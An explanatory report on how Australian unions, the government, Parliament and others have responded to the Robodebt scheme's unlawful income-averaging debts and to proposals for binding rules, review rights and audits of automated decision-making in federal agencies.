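# Australian unions on Robodebt and automated decisions in government

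## What Robodebt was and what the Royal Commission recommended

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and used automated income calculations to raise debts against people who had received welfare payments. The disputed debts were based on income averaging, which treats a person's yearly income as if it were earned evenly across fortnights. The government had no legal basis for treating the result as proof of a debt. It stopped doing so in November 2019 and later refunded about 750 million Australian dollars. In 2022 a newly elected government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She reported in July 2023.

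Two union bodies have pressed for limits on automated decisions since then. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) is the national federation to which most of the country's unions belong. The Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU) is the ACTU affiliate for staff of the Australian Public Service (APS), the departments and agencies of the federal government. Its members include staff who had to work with Robodebt at Centrelink, the service that pays welfare benefits.

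Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system to make, recommend or guide all or part of an official decision, with or without artificial intelligence. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance for officials who commission new laws, defines the term broadly. It covers decisions a computer makes alone, as well as recommendations to officials, preliminary assessments, summaries, and data matching to establish facts. Most federal ADM is simpler than the name suggests. The Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), gives the example of a system that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Robodebt also followed set rules, and at its core it compared two figures and did a division.

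### How the scheme turned a mismatch into a debt

For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which then ran Centrelink, compared its records with those of the tax office. People on benefits declared their earnings each fortnight, while employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over a financial year. A gap between the two can mean someone declared too little. Before Robodebt, a gap only started an inquiry, according to the Royal Commission's overview as it appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Compliance officers took up about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, checked each one, contacted the recipient and, if the gap remained, required the employer to supply pay details.

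Robodebt kept the match and dropped most of the inquiry. It worked in this order:

1. The system compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared. The first round took in 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13.
2. Where the figures differed, DHS wrote to the person, who had to go online and explain the difference.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the gap, or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had stated.
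4. Any fortnight in which the average exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit counted as an overpayment. DHS raised a debt for the sum, to which it could add a 10 per cent penalty.
5. DHS then recovered the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds or sending in debt collectors.

The third step shifted the burden of proof. Recipients now had to disprove a debt that an officer would previously have had to establish, for work done as long as five years earlier. DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. The department also left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters, to push people online. Even someone who answered the letter by logging on and correctly confirming the yearly total could receive an averaged debt as a result, without being warned.

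DHS had reason to foresee how often debts would be based on averaging, because only about 40 per cent of people made contact in its 2015 pilots. According to the department's figures in the same overview, by 27 January 2017 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

An example with simplified benefit rules shows the size of the error. Suppose a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in total, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no other income. Suppose also that people on benefits can earn $150 a fortnight before their benefit is reduced, and lose 60 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

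| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income ($26,000 ÷ 26) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Averaged income above $150 | no benefit to reduce | $850 |
| False overpayment (60 per cent) | none | $510 |

The false debt comes to $6,630 over 13 fortnights, and a 10 per cent penalty would raise it to $7,293. The person has declared everything truthfully and owes nothing. If the employer had stated the exact dates of the job, the same division would have given $2,000 for each working fortnight and zero for the rest, and no debt would have appeared. But employers only had to state the financial year.

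Averaging also produces the same debt for this person as for a dishonest one. Someone who earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight all year, and hid it while on benefits for 13 fortnights, would owe the same $6,630. Only pay records for those fortnights can separate the two cases. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) restates the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme made too little allowance for people who earned nothing, or less than one 26th of their yearly income, in a fortnight on benefits.

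### The law, the end of the scheme and the sums

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income, so that people got help in the fortnights when their earnings fell. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not fit that rule. But the proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission, and found that two former officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. The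 National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct and referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked admissible evidence.

After the pilots, DHS launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed federal decisions, set aside some individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The overview in Tasmanian Times recounts that DHS fixed those cases one at a time and kept averaging. Two Federal Court challenges finally forced the government to address the problem. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. On 19 November the responsible minister announced that the government would no longer raise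 debts based solely on such data. Eight days later it conceded the test case of Deanna Amato, whose lawyers described the outcome in Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019).

In June 2021, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court made a wider declaration when approving the settlement of a class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It applies to people whose benefit depended on fortnightly income. A debt decision against them was invalid if officials assumed they had earned more than they reported and based this solely on averaged tax data, without evidence of a constant fortnightly wage or other supporting evidence. The defect lay in the evidence, so an official who had done the same averaging by hand would have made an equally invalid decision. Since 2001, a separate provision of social security law had expressly allowed computer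 programs to make decisions.

The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, a little over $4,000 each on average, and had collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. Beach repeated these court figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) when he approved a second settlement. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower, at $746 million refunded and $1.751 billion written off.

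Robodebt raised debts based on averaging against 433,000 people, though some sources give larger numbers. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives "more than 500,000 victims", and the class action had about 648,000 members. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a summary of the first settlement, the class included people whose debts officials had worked out from payslips and bank statements.

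The 2021 settlement provided $112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. Documents uncovered by the Royal Commission then supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, and Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. Of the new money, $475 million is for compensation, including a litigation funder's commission, and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. The last claimants are currently projected to receive their payments by the end of July 2028.

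### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

Holmes counted the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, and two of her recommendations deal with ADM across the federal government. The full text is in the list that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) published. In the first part of recommendation 17.1, Holmes proposed that the Commonwealth, meaning the federal government, should consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The second part sets out what should hold wherever agencies use ADM:

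- People affected by decisions should have a clear path to seek review.
- Departmental websites should contain information that ADM is in use, with a plain-language explanation of how the process works.
- Agencies should make business rules and algorithms available, so that independent experts can scrutinise them. Business rules are the instructions that turn law and policy into steps a system can follow.

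The Royal Commission recommended that the Commonwealth consider establishing a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making (recommendation 17.2). Its audits would cover the technical aspects of each system and its effects on fairness, bias and ease of use for clients.

Holmes asked the government only to *consider* a law and an auditor, but said that review, explanation and publication *should* accompany any ADM. She did not ask for an official to make every final decision or specify that a human must carry out the review. A general notice on a website would satisfy the text of 17.1, even if the person affected by a decision never learned that a computer had made it. She went further elsewhere in the report. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes a passage on telling people when they are subject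 to ADM and how to challenge the outcome.

Recommendations 13.1 and 13.2 concern the CPSU's members more directly. Some frontline staff had warned managers about the scheme. Holmes recommended that Services Australia, the successor to DHS, genuinely consult frontline staff when it designs new programs and give them better ways to provide feedback.

### The government's response

In November 2023, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, outright or in principle, in its *Government Response* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2023). The Royal Commission counted 57 because it included an unnumbered proposal at the end of its list to repeal section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts Cabinet documents from release. The government classed that proposal as a "closing observation" and rejected it on the ground that ministers need to argue freely in private. Both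 counts are defensible, but "all 56 accepted" leaves out the rejected proposal.

Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 were among those the government accepted outright. Holmes had asked it to consider a law and a body, so full acceptance committed it only to considering them. On 17.1 it promised to "consider opportunities for legislative reform". On 17.2 it promised appropriate oversight of automation in service delivery, and again undertook to consider creating or expanding an auditing body. Earlier in the same document, ministers wrote more firmly that the government "has committed to developing" a comprehensive and consistent legal framework for ADM, though this did not commit it to enacting one. None of these passages contains a date.

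The government's response to the three safeguards in recommendation 17.1 was uneven. It said its consideration of a new law would include review pathways and transparency about the use and workings of ADM. It referred to transparency that would "enable independent scrutiny", but did not repeat the recommendation's wording on making business rules and algorithms available. Its most concrete undertakings came from a separate reform of privacy law. Privacy policies would have to set out the types of personal information used in automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and individuals would gain a right to ask for meaningful information about how those decisions are made. Public consultation on the broader framework began a year later, in November 2024.

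## What the CPSU and the ACTU argue and ask for

The CPSU argues from the experience of staff who worked on Robodebt debts. They could see from individual files that many of the sums were wrong, and they told their managers, who carried on. The union concludes that before an agency automates decisions, it should consult the staff who know the work, be open about what the system does and accept binding limits on it. These steps should come first because a faulty rule in an automated system harms everyone whose circumstances trigger it, while an officer who misreads a payslip harms one person.

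### What staff warned about

According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings, DHS compliance officer Colleen Taylor worried that the new process could not find all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then her assistant director and director. On 25 January 2017, with the scheme under heavy public criticism, the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. This was false. Taylor emailed Campbell her concerns the same day, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with them.

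Two weeks earlier, a long-serving Centrelink worker had gone to a journalist. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection by an advocacy group, includes the five main errors this whistleblower described:

- The system counted some income twice because it misidentified employers or types of income.
- It included income that should not have counted at all.
- It miscalculated how much benefit people had received.
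- It added the 10 per cent penalty in cases where none applied.
- Officers were working under directions that made it hard for them to correct mistakes. In particular, they could not check the system's results against evidence that the person or the employer had already supplied.

This list does not include income averaging, the flaw that brought the scheme down in court, and its absence strengthens the union's argument. Lawyers could find that flaw by comparing the proposal with the Social Security Act, but it took people who handled the files to notice that the system was counting the same wages twice. A legal check before launch would probably have missed some of the faults on the list.

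Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, learned of the whistleblower's account on 10 January 2017. Within 15 minutes he had dictated comments for the journalist, none of which dealt with incorrect debts. A media statement dismissed the claims as "incorrect". The department then introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some staff concerns were valid. During 2016, officials had left those concerns out of their briefings to the minister and reported record numbers of reviews and savings.

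DHS also had its own evidence that the method was unreliable. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a 2014 DHS analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated manually. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing.

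The CPSU goes further and says that staff who spoke out were "ignored, silenced and even threatened". The findings on Taylor and the whistleblower clearly show that senior people ignored warnings. The evidence of silencing comes largely from staff who would not give their names. Macdonald notes that anonymous public servants throughout the Royal Commission's report described feeling silenced, and that some left the public service. Johnson (2023) describes a batch of late submissions in which frontline staff wrote that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. These writers feared repercussions, which is a good reason to stay anonymous, but anonymity makes their accounts harder to test. The union's statement that staff knew the scheme was illegal is therefore less well supported than its statement that they knew many debts were wrong.

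### How the CPSU's demands grew

In 2023 the CPSU mainly wanted accountability and for staff to be heard. Three days before the Royal Commission reported, the union's national secretary, Melissa Donnelly, published a newspaper column that opened with a Centrelink worker telling her, "if only they had asked any of us". Donnelly accused managers of using the APS Code of Conduct, the rules on public servants' behaviour, to silence critics. She called for whistleblower protections that would let staff get independent advice from their union, and for more permanent staff at Services Australia. She mentioned automation only once, including "no more blanket automation" in a list of what members wanted.

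When the report came out, the CPSU specifically praised the recommendations on consulting frontline workers. That November it welcomed the government's response but said the accepted recommendations still lacked resources. It also noted that the government had accepted seven recommendations only in principle, including those for more face-to-face service and more social workers. The CPSU did not mention recommendations 17.1 or 17.2, on a legal framework and an auditor for ADM, in either statement.

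Consultation alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt. Managers had Taylor's warnings, and officials had legal advice against income averaging, but they were under pressure to deliver savings and went ahead. An agency can sincerely consult its staff and still overrule them. The recommendations the CPSU praised are also limited to Services Australia, but the union has members across the APS.

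By 2024 the union was asking for rules about who makes decisions. The public accounts committee, a parliamentary committee that scrutinises federal spending, was then examining the use of AI in government. Its findings appear in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*. The CPSU, which cited Robodebt in its submission, proposed two requirements:

- Staff employed under the Public Service Act 1999 should oversee the setting of parameters for ADM, meaning the rules and limits by which a system works.
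- AI could make recommendations, but "the final decision should always rest with an APS employee".

The second requirement is that an official make the final decision in every case, which protects even people who never reply to a letter. Under human review, an official only reconsiders a decision already made, usually because the affected person has complained. Most people in the 2015 pilots did not respond to DHS, so a safeguard that depended on people coming forward would have missed many of them.

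Robodebt's history casts some doubt on both requirements, though. The scheme began as an idea in DHS's own compliance branch, so public servants did oversee its parameters. Officials also took part in individual cases. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a manual version of the program started in July 2015, before the online system, and dramatically increased the use of averaging. In 2017 Tudge added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Even so, DHS used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debt calculations from 2017–18 to 2019–20.

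An official who must apply a bad rule, and is not allowed to look at the evidence on file, adds little protection. For the CPSU's proposal to work, the person making the final decision would need the time to examine the case and the authority to reject the system's result. Staff who do the work would also need to help oversee the system's parameters, alongside the managers responsible for the savings. The union's long-standing demand for protection when staff speak out matters because an officer who fears punishment is unlikely to overrule the system.

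Insisting on an *APS employee* also serves the union's interest in permanent public service jobs. The public-interest argument for it is that APS staff are legally required to act with care, diligence and integrity in their work.

Rebecca Fawcett, then the union's deputy secretary, gave evidence to the same committee in December 2024. She said it was unclear how widely agencies across the APS had deployed AI. This is a problem for any regulation of ADM, because staff and auditors cannot check systems they do not know about. Fawcett also raised the use of AI in recruitment, which affects public servants themselves. The union had heard anecdotally of programs that favoured candidates who used tools such as ChatGPT to improve their applications. It wanted extra protections to stop AI from filtering out candidates, arguing that only humans could uphold the principle of appointment on merit.

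In 2026 the CPSU went from seeking conditions on automation to seeking a pause. At a town hall meeting on 2 September, 98 per cent of those attending voted to suspend complex ADM until the government had a "clear and mandatory" framework in place. By complex ADM the union chiefly means decisions in which an algorithm determines a person's access to support or its level. This definition depends on the decision's effect on the person, however simple the calculation. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple division, but it retrospectively changed how much support people had been entitled to, so a pause defined this way should cover a similar scheme. If "complex" came to mean technically sophisticated, such a scheme would fall outside the pause.

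Fawcett, by then the union's leader, reported the vote to the Joint Select Committee on AI, a federal parliamentary inquiry, on 30 October. She appeared with Ikini Frape, a union delegate. The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026) quotes Frape asking the committee whether staff and customers would be able to understand how a system had reached a decision, who would be responsible for a mistake, and how a customer could have it corrected. She also asked what staff could do when a system is wrong, "as they tried to do during robodebt".

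The questions about explanation and correction largely overlap with recommendation 17.1. The question about staff goes further and addresses the problem Taylor faced in 2016. Someone who receives a false debt can ask for a review of that debt, but an officer who notices the same error in 50 files needs a way to have the whole system stopped.

Fawcett also warned the committee that governments might mistake the extra capacity AI gives staff for a budget saving. The union's submission criticised a British government analysis that estimated billions in savings from automating public services without considering whether existing AI models could do the work. Robodebt is a useful precedent. Its predicted savings depended on removing staff from the process, but the online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of people on short-term contracts and through labour hire to answer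 enquiries, and the scheme was never going to deliver the savings ministers had advertised.

Other evidence had less to do with Robodebt. Frape said that routine administrative tasks give staff a rest from complex and stressful work, so automating them could increase burnout. Citing research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she told the committee that AI use could weaken critical thinking and might increase the risk of dementia. She also raised data security, bias and the use of First Nations knowledge without consent.

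The CPSU is pursuing some of its aims through service-wide bargaining, in which unions and the government negotiate pay and conditions common to APS agencies, which then become binding in enterprise agreements. The union's current claims cover human decision-making, surveillance, job security and training. Bargaining could produce enforceable commitments sooner than a new law. But an enterprise agreement binds an agency as an employer, so staff and their union can enforce it but a person who receives a wrong debt notice cannot.

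### What the survey and the vote can show

The CPSU surveyed APS workers from August to October 2024. The Parliament of Australia reports these results:

| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Use AI to assist with their work | 12% |
| Have had no training on using AI at work | 92% |
| Feel equipped to use AI tools at work | 16% |
| Are concerned about AI in recruitment | 85% |
| Have taken part in an APS recruitment process that used AI | 20% |

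More than half of the people in the last group had had problems with the process. The committee did not say how many people responded or how the union found them, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error or judge how well the respondents represent the APS. People worried about AI may have been more likely to answer a union survey about it.

Most of the 92 per cent of respondents without training did not use AI at work, and some may not have needed training at the time. The share of AI users without training is more useful to know. If the percentages share the same base, 12 per cent of respondents used AI but only 8 per cent had received training, so at least a third of users had no training, even if every trained person used AI. By the same reasoning, at least half of those who felt equipped had never been trained.

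Other evidence supports the union on training. In the first half of 2024 the government trialled Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Of the participants who had received at least three forms of training, 75 per cent were confident using it, 28 percentage points more than among those who had received one. More confident people may have sought out more training, so the gap does not prove that training increased confidence. Confidence is also a poor measure of whether someone would notice a wrong result.

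The survey provides little information about ADM because its questions were about AI, and Robodebt did not use AI. A Centrelink officer who worked all day with a rules-based debt system could truthfully have answered that they did not use AI. The results are also two years old, which is a long time for a measure of AI use.

The September 2026 vote has different limits. About 400 members attended, so 98 per cent means roughly 390 people. Members who attend a union meeting on automation are likely to care more about it than their colleagues do. The proposal, as Fawcett described it, also combined a pause with a condition for ending it. Someone who wanted mandatory rules but feared that a pause would delay payments would have had to accept or reject both. The result shows that active members strongly support the leadership's position, but not how many public servants would support a pause or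 whether they would prefer it to keeping the systems running with stronger rights of review.

### The ACTU's general principles

The CPSU makes most of the argument from Robodebt. The ACTU offers general principles about AI at work, and its main statements on the subject do not rely on the scheme. The fullest is *Artificial Intelligence*, the policy its Congress adopted in 2024. Its position on final decisions is similar to the CPSU's but covers the whole economy. Under the policy, AI may assist and augment people's work but must not replace human oversight or final decision-making, and any law that lets humans hand over this responsibility must change. Taken literally, this demand would cover the social security provision that has allowed computer programs to make decisions since 2001.

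The policy's most detailed safeguard is a right to explanation and review. Decisions that affect workers, including those made with AI, must be open to challenge both inside the organisation and before an outside body. Workers must be able to learn how and why a decision was made, and who made it. The clause protects people as workers, so it would help a public servant whom an algorithm had rejected for promotion, but not a person whose benefit an algorithm had cut.

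The policy's clause on workplace injuries comes closest to Robodebt. The ACTU wants governments to ensure that injured workers do not face AI-based decisions when they seek or rely on accident compensation. Like Centrelink clients, these workers are claiming a payment, often at a difficult time. The clause would keep AI out of the decision entirely, which is stricter than the CPSU's proposal to let AI recommend and an official decide. But it covers only AI, so it might not stop an insurer from using a simple formula like Robodebt's. Elsewhere the ACTU calls for a charter of workers' rights that would also cover "automation generally".

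The CPSU and the ACTU hold similar positions on consultation. The ACTU wants employers to consult workers before making final decisions about new technology, and it doesn't want employers to be able to excuse themselves by blaming the machine. In some fields, such as medical decision-making, it wants workers to have the right to refuse AI altogether in the public interest. It also wants to remove the legal limits on what unions and employers may bargain over, which would give affiliates such as the CPSU more room to negotiate about AI.

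The ACTU's media releases cover similar themes. Before a Senate hearing in May 2024, the ACTU (2024) listed surveillance, discrimination, and hiring and firing by algorithm among the risks to workers. The ACTU's *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* (2025) called for employers to consult staff before introducing new AI, and for agreements with guarantees on job security, retraining and transparency. Neither release mentions Robodebt. Both are about relations between workers and employers, whereas the people who suffered most from Robodebt were the agency's clients.

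The ACTU rejects voluntary codes and wants legally binding rules and a National Artificial Intelligence Authority. The authority's stated task in the 2024 policy is to coordinate work on AI across government. The auditor that Holmes suggested would have the narrower and more intrusive job of checking the automated systems themselves. An authority that only coordinated policy might not have examined Robodebt. To catch a similar scheme, it would need the power to inspect individual systems, including those that use no AI.

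## How the government, Parliament and others answer

The government accepts that Robodebt exposed a real danger in automation, but a spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said in September 2026 that the lesson was to make automation lawful, transparent and accountable, with human oversight, rather than to stop using technology. The CPSU would agree with most of that. It differs from the government mainly on timing, because it wants complex ADM to stop until binding rules exist, while ministers are working on the rules with the systems running.

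### The Attorney-General's framework

The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. According to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), the department spoke with 46 stakeholders, including employee organisations, welfare and disability advocates, legal aid services and business bodies. It asked what protections people wanted when agencies use automated decision-making, but did not offer a draft law for comment.

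In the month the consultation opened, ministers published the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), a table of progress on the Royal Commission's recommendations. It lists recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, on a legal framework and an auditor, as "Ongoing", and 13.1 and 13.2, on listening to frontline staff, as "Implemented". For 13.2, the government had promised that agencies would have processes to gather feedback. Such processes do not oblige managers to act on what staff tell them, as Colleen Taylor found.

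In August 2025 the Attorney-General's Department published a three-page summary of the feedback it had received. Only 20 people had completed its survey, far too few to represent the public, and people who answer a government survey on ADM probably know more about it than most. Even so, six of the 20 did not know that agencies used ADM to make decisions. None wanted looser rules for computers than for human officials.

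In the 41 written submissions and the meetings, people told the department they wanted agencies to disclose how far a computer was involved in a decision and to explain the result in terms they could understand. They also wanted risk checks before a system starts, monitoring and audits once it is running, and information about how to seek review. They thought agencies should be exempt from the safeguards only in exceptional circumstances, such as national security or law enforcement.

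The department reported support for "clear pathways for human intervention at different and appropriate stages". Its examples were oversight, review, auditing and replacing an incorrect decision. An agency could provide all of these while automating every initial decision, so this theme is closer to human review than to the CPSU's rule that an APS employee should always make the final decision.

The summary first says that the department "is considering the development of" a framework, but later says that it is considering the feedback "in the development of" one. Nearly two years after the government accepted recommendation 17.1, it was therefore unclear whether the department was writing a framework or still deciding whether to write one.

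Ministers were clearer on 20 July 2026, when they released a list of AI safety priorities. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Wells, Rishworth and colleagues undertook to develop a framework "to better regulate" automated decision-making (ADM) within federal agencies, with Rowland in charge. They also promised to legislate a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing harm to their users. They made no such promise for the ADM framework, which could end up as an Act, a binding code or guidance.

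The industry minister, Tim Ayres, gave some idea of the intended content on the day. Ikonomou, in *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*, quotes him promising "a clear code of practice" for the whole public service, with "always a person and responsibility in the chain of decision making". That requirement is weak on its own, since Robodebt had people in the chain too. Asked whether the scheme had shown the need for human intervention, Ayres replied that the government wanted to apply the technology fairly and earn public confidence. He did not say what the person in the chain would have to do.

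Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making and society, were unimpressed by the promise, which they described as a "renewed commitment" to something the Royal Commission had recommended three years earlier.

Two other proposed laws are easy to confuse with the ADM framework. Sinha and Maguire (2026), in *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027*, report that on 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a law for early 2027 that would set national standards for AI. Rowland is also responsible for a privacy reform, on which she took submissions until 18 September. Rowland (2026), *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age*, describes limits on the information companies may collect and a right to have large platforms erase personal data, but does not mention automated decisions by government. Unlike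 the ADM framework, the privacy reform has reached the stage of draft legislation, so people can argue over its exact wording.

The government has decided to set up a framework and has chosen who will lead it. It has not announced whether the rules will be in legislation, whether an auditor will enforce them, which cases an official must decide, or when the framework will start. It has not introduced a bill of its own.

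### What ministers offer workers

The Australian Government (2026) gave its fullest reply on AI at work on 1 April 2026, in its response to a Senate inquiry into the adoption of AI. It committed to "fair, safe and cooperative workplaces", with training, consultation and help for people whose jobs change, so that workers have "a meaningful say". Under these terms a union could argue against a new system before an employer introduced it, but could not block it.

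Ministers have also given unions a place to negotiate in the Artificial Intelligence Workplace and Employment Forum, which brings together government, employers and unions. Safety is one of the forum's five agreed priorities. Like the ACTU's own agenda, the forum deals with workers rather than with people whose benefits depend on an agency's system.

In the April response, ministers wrote that established laws, including administrative, privacy and workplace law, would "remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI. Robodebt partly supports this argument, since the debts were invalid under existing law. But enforcing that law against the government took more than four years and two court challenges. The unions' better argument for new rules is that such rules could expose an unlawful system sooner, even if they did not prohibit anything that is now lawful.

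The same response set out $29.8 million over four years for an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced AI models and advise ministers and regulators. The institute will not be a regulator, so it falls short of the binding authority the ACTU wants.

The government is expanding its own use of AI. In July 2025 it launched GovAI, a secure service on which agencies can build AI tools, and in November it released a plan to increase the use of AI across the APS. The plan includes a chat assistant for public servants. The CPSU's proposed pause would not affect most office work of this kind. It is unclear whether the pause would apply to an assistant that summarises a claimant's file for the officer who decides the claim. Federal guidance on drafting laws counts summaries as ADM, but the officer still makes the decision.

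Ministers expect these tools to improve services and productivity. The CPSU doubts the savings, and the Treasury has not produced a figure that would resolve this disagreement. Its officials told the parliamentary AI inquiry in October that they had not formally calculated the net national benefit of investing in AI infrastructure, because the technology was changing too fast. The Queenslander reported that Jeremy Lawson, a senior Treasury official, said any single figure would be "too rubbery" to base decisions on alone, but that the long-term benefit remained substantial. That evidence was about infrastructure, so it is of little use in estimating what automating a particular welfare payment would save.

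### Legislating without a pause

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, agrees with the unions that the rules are overdue and with the government that automation is worth having. She told the House of Representatives that ADM can process routine decisions faster and more consistently than people alone can. She said it can also give public servants more time for cases that need judgement and empathy, and help the government run very large programs such as the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability.

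These advantages are most convincing for simple ADM systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies, which the Senate committee's chapter on ADM cites, describes a range of systems that starts with traditional rules-based ones. If the rules are right and the facts are known, an official has little to add. Robodebt lacked the facts, so an agency needs to check the evidence going into a system as well as the system's technical complexity.

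Business makes a similar case for AI at work, also with conditions. In *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, Simon Crow of the payroll company ADP told Dynamic Business that organisations were using AI to cut administrative work and free employees for more valuable tasks. He wanted employers to involve staff early, explain where human judgement remains essential and keep processes such as payroll accurate and accountable. He cited ADP research that found 44 per cent of Australian workers used AI several times a week, but only 13 per cent expected it to improve their job responsibilities over the coming year.

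Chaney introduced her Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September, five days after the CPSU's vote for a pause. The clearest outline of its contents is in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Parliament. The outline is machine-written, and OPAX warns that such summaries can contain errors. According to it, the bill would:

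- prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements;
- make agencies assess the risks before they automate an action the bill covers;
- give people notice and a meaningful explanation when an automated decision affects them;
- require that a human be able to override high-risk systems, and preserve existing avenues of review;
- create a public register of systems, and give the Ombudsman the power to review and audit them.

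The bill would not itself authorise any automation. Agencies would still need that authority from another law.

A risk assessment would have forced DHS to write down how Robodebt's income averaging affected people with uneven earnings, and an auditor could have asked for the 2014 analysis, in which debts calculated by averaging almost always differed from those calculated manually. The ban on automating discretion would have helped less, because averaging replaced a search for facts rather than a judgement. Audits also depend on honest answers, which the Ombudsman did not get about Robodebt in 2017.

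The bill is less strict than the CPSU's position in two ways. It requires that an official be able to override a high-risk system, whereas the union wants an official to decide every case. It would also let agencies keep using ADM under the new safeguards, without a general suspension first. Avoiding a suspension helps people who are waiting for payments that a system calculates correctly. But if an algorithm has wrongly cut someone's support, the bill's value to them depends on how quickly an official uses the power to override.

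Chaney's main example is aged care, where an automated tool has determined older people's support packages. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), she says the government acted only after complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and a Senate revolt, and then only for results that were "clearly incorrect". She argues that a single standard for all agencies would avoid repeating this process in the NDIS or at Centrelink. Patricia Sparrow, who leads the older people's organisation COTA Australia, supports urgent safeguards and comes close to the unions' argument about timing. She says the government should not automate important decisions today while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow". Ross Joyce of the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations calls for human oversight and a meaningful right to human review.

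Some claims in the campaign for the bill overstate the government's earlier promises or understate its recent ones. Chaney told the House that the government had accepted recommendations to introduce a framework and establish a monitoring body, but it had accepted recommendations only to consider both. The Medical Republic reported that there was still no commitment to safeguards, although ministers had promised in July to develop a framework. Chaney also cites a survey in which nearly 80 per cent wanted mandatory rules, but it came from her own consultation in one electorate, Curtin in Western Australia, so it is not evidence of what Australians as a whole think.

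The bill is still before Parliament, and OPAX lists no vote on it. Labor has a majority in the House, so the bill cannot pass there without government support.

### What parliamentary committees recommended

Four inquiries since late 2024 have dealt with some part of the unions' case. The Senate committee on adopting AI came closest to supporting their demand for binding rules on automated decisions in government. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, November 2024) recommended implementing the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, along with the Privacy Act review's proposals on automated decisions.

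A House committee on employment followed in February 2025 with a report on the digital transformation of work. Its chair, Lisa Chesters, said in the House of Representatives' *‘The Future of Work’ report released* (2025) that the benefits of AI and ADM "need to be shared between employers and workers". The committee wanted meaningful consultation with employees and a work health and safety code that would ban "final decision-making without any human oversight", as Information Age reported in *Using AI to hire workers is high risk*. Because the ban would apply only where there was no human oversight at all, an employer could comply by having a manager monitor a system that made the decisions, which would not satisfy the CPSU. The proposal also would not cover welfare debts, because it concerns decisions about workers.

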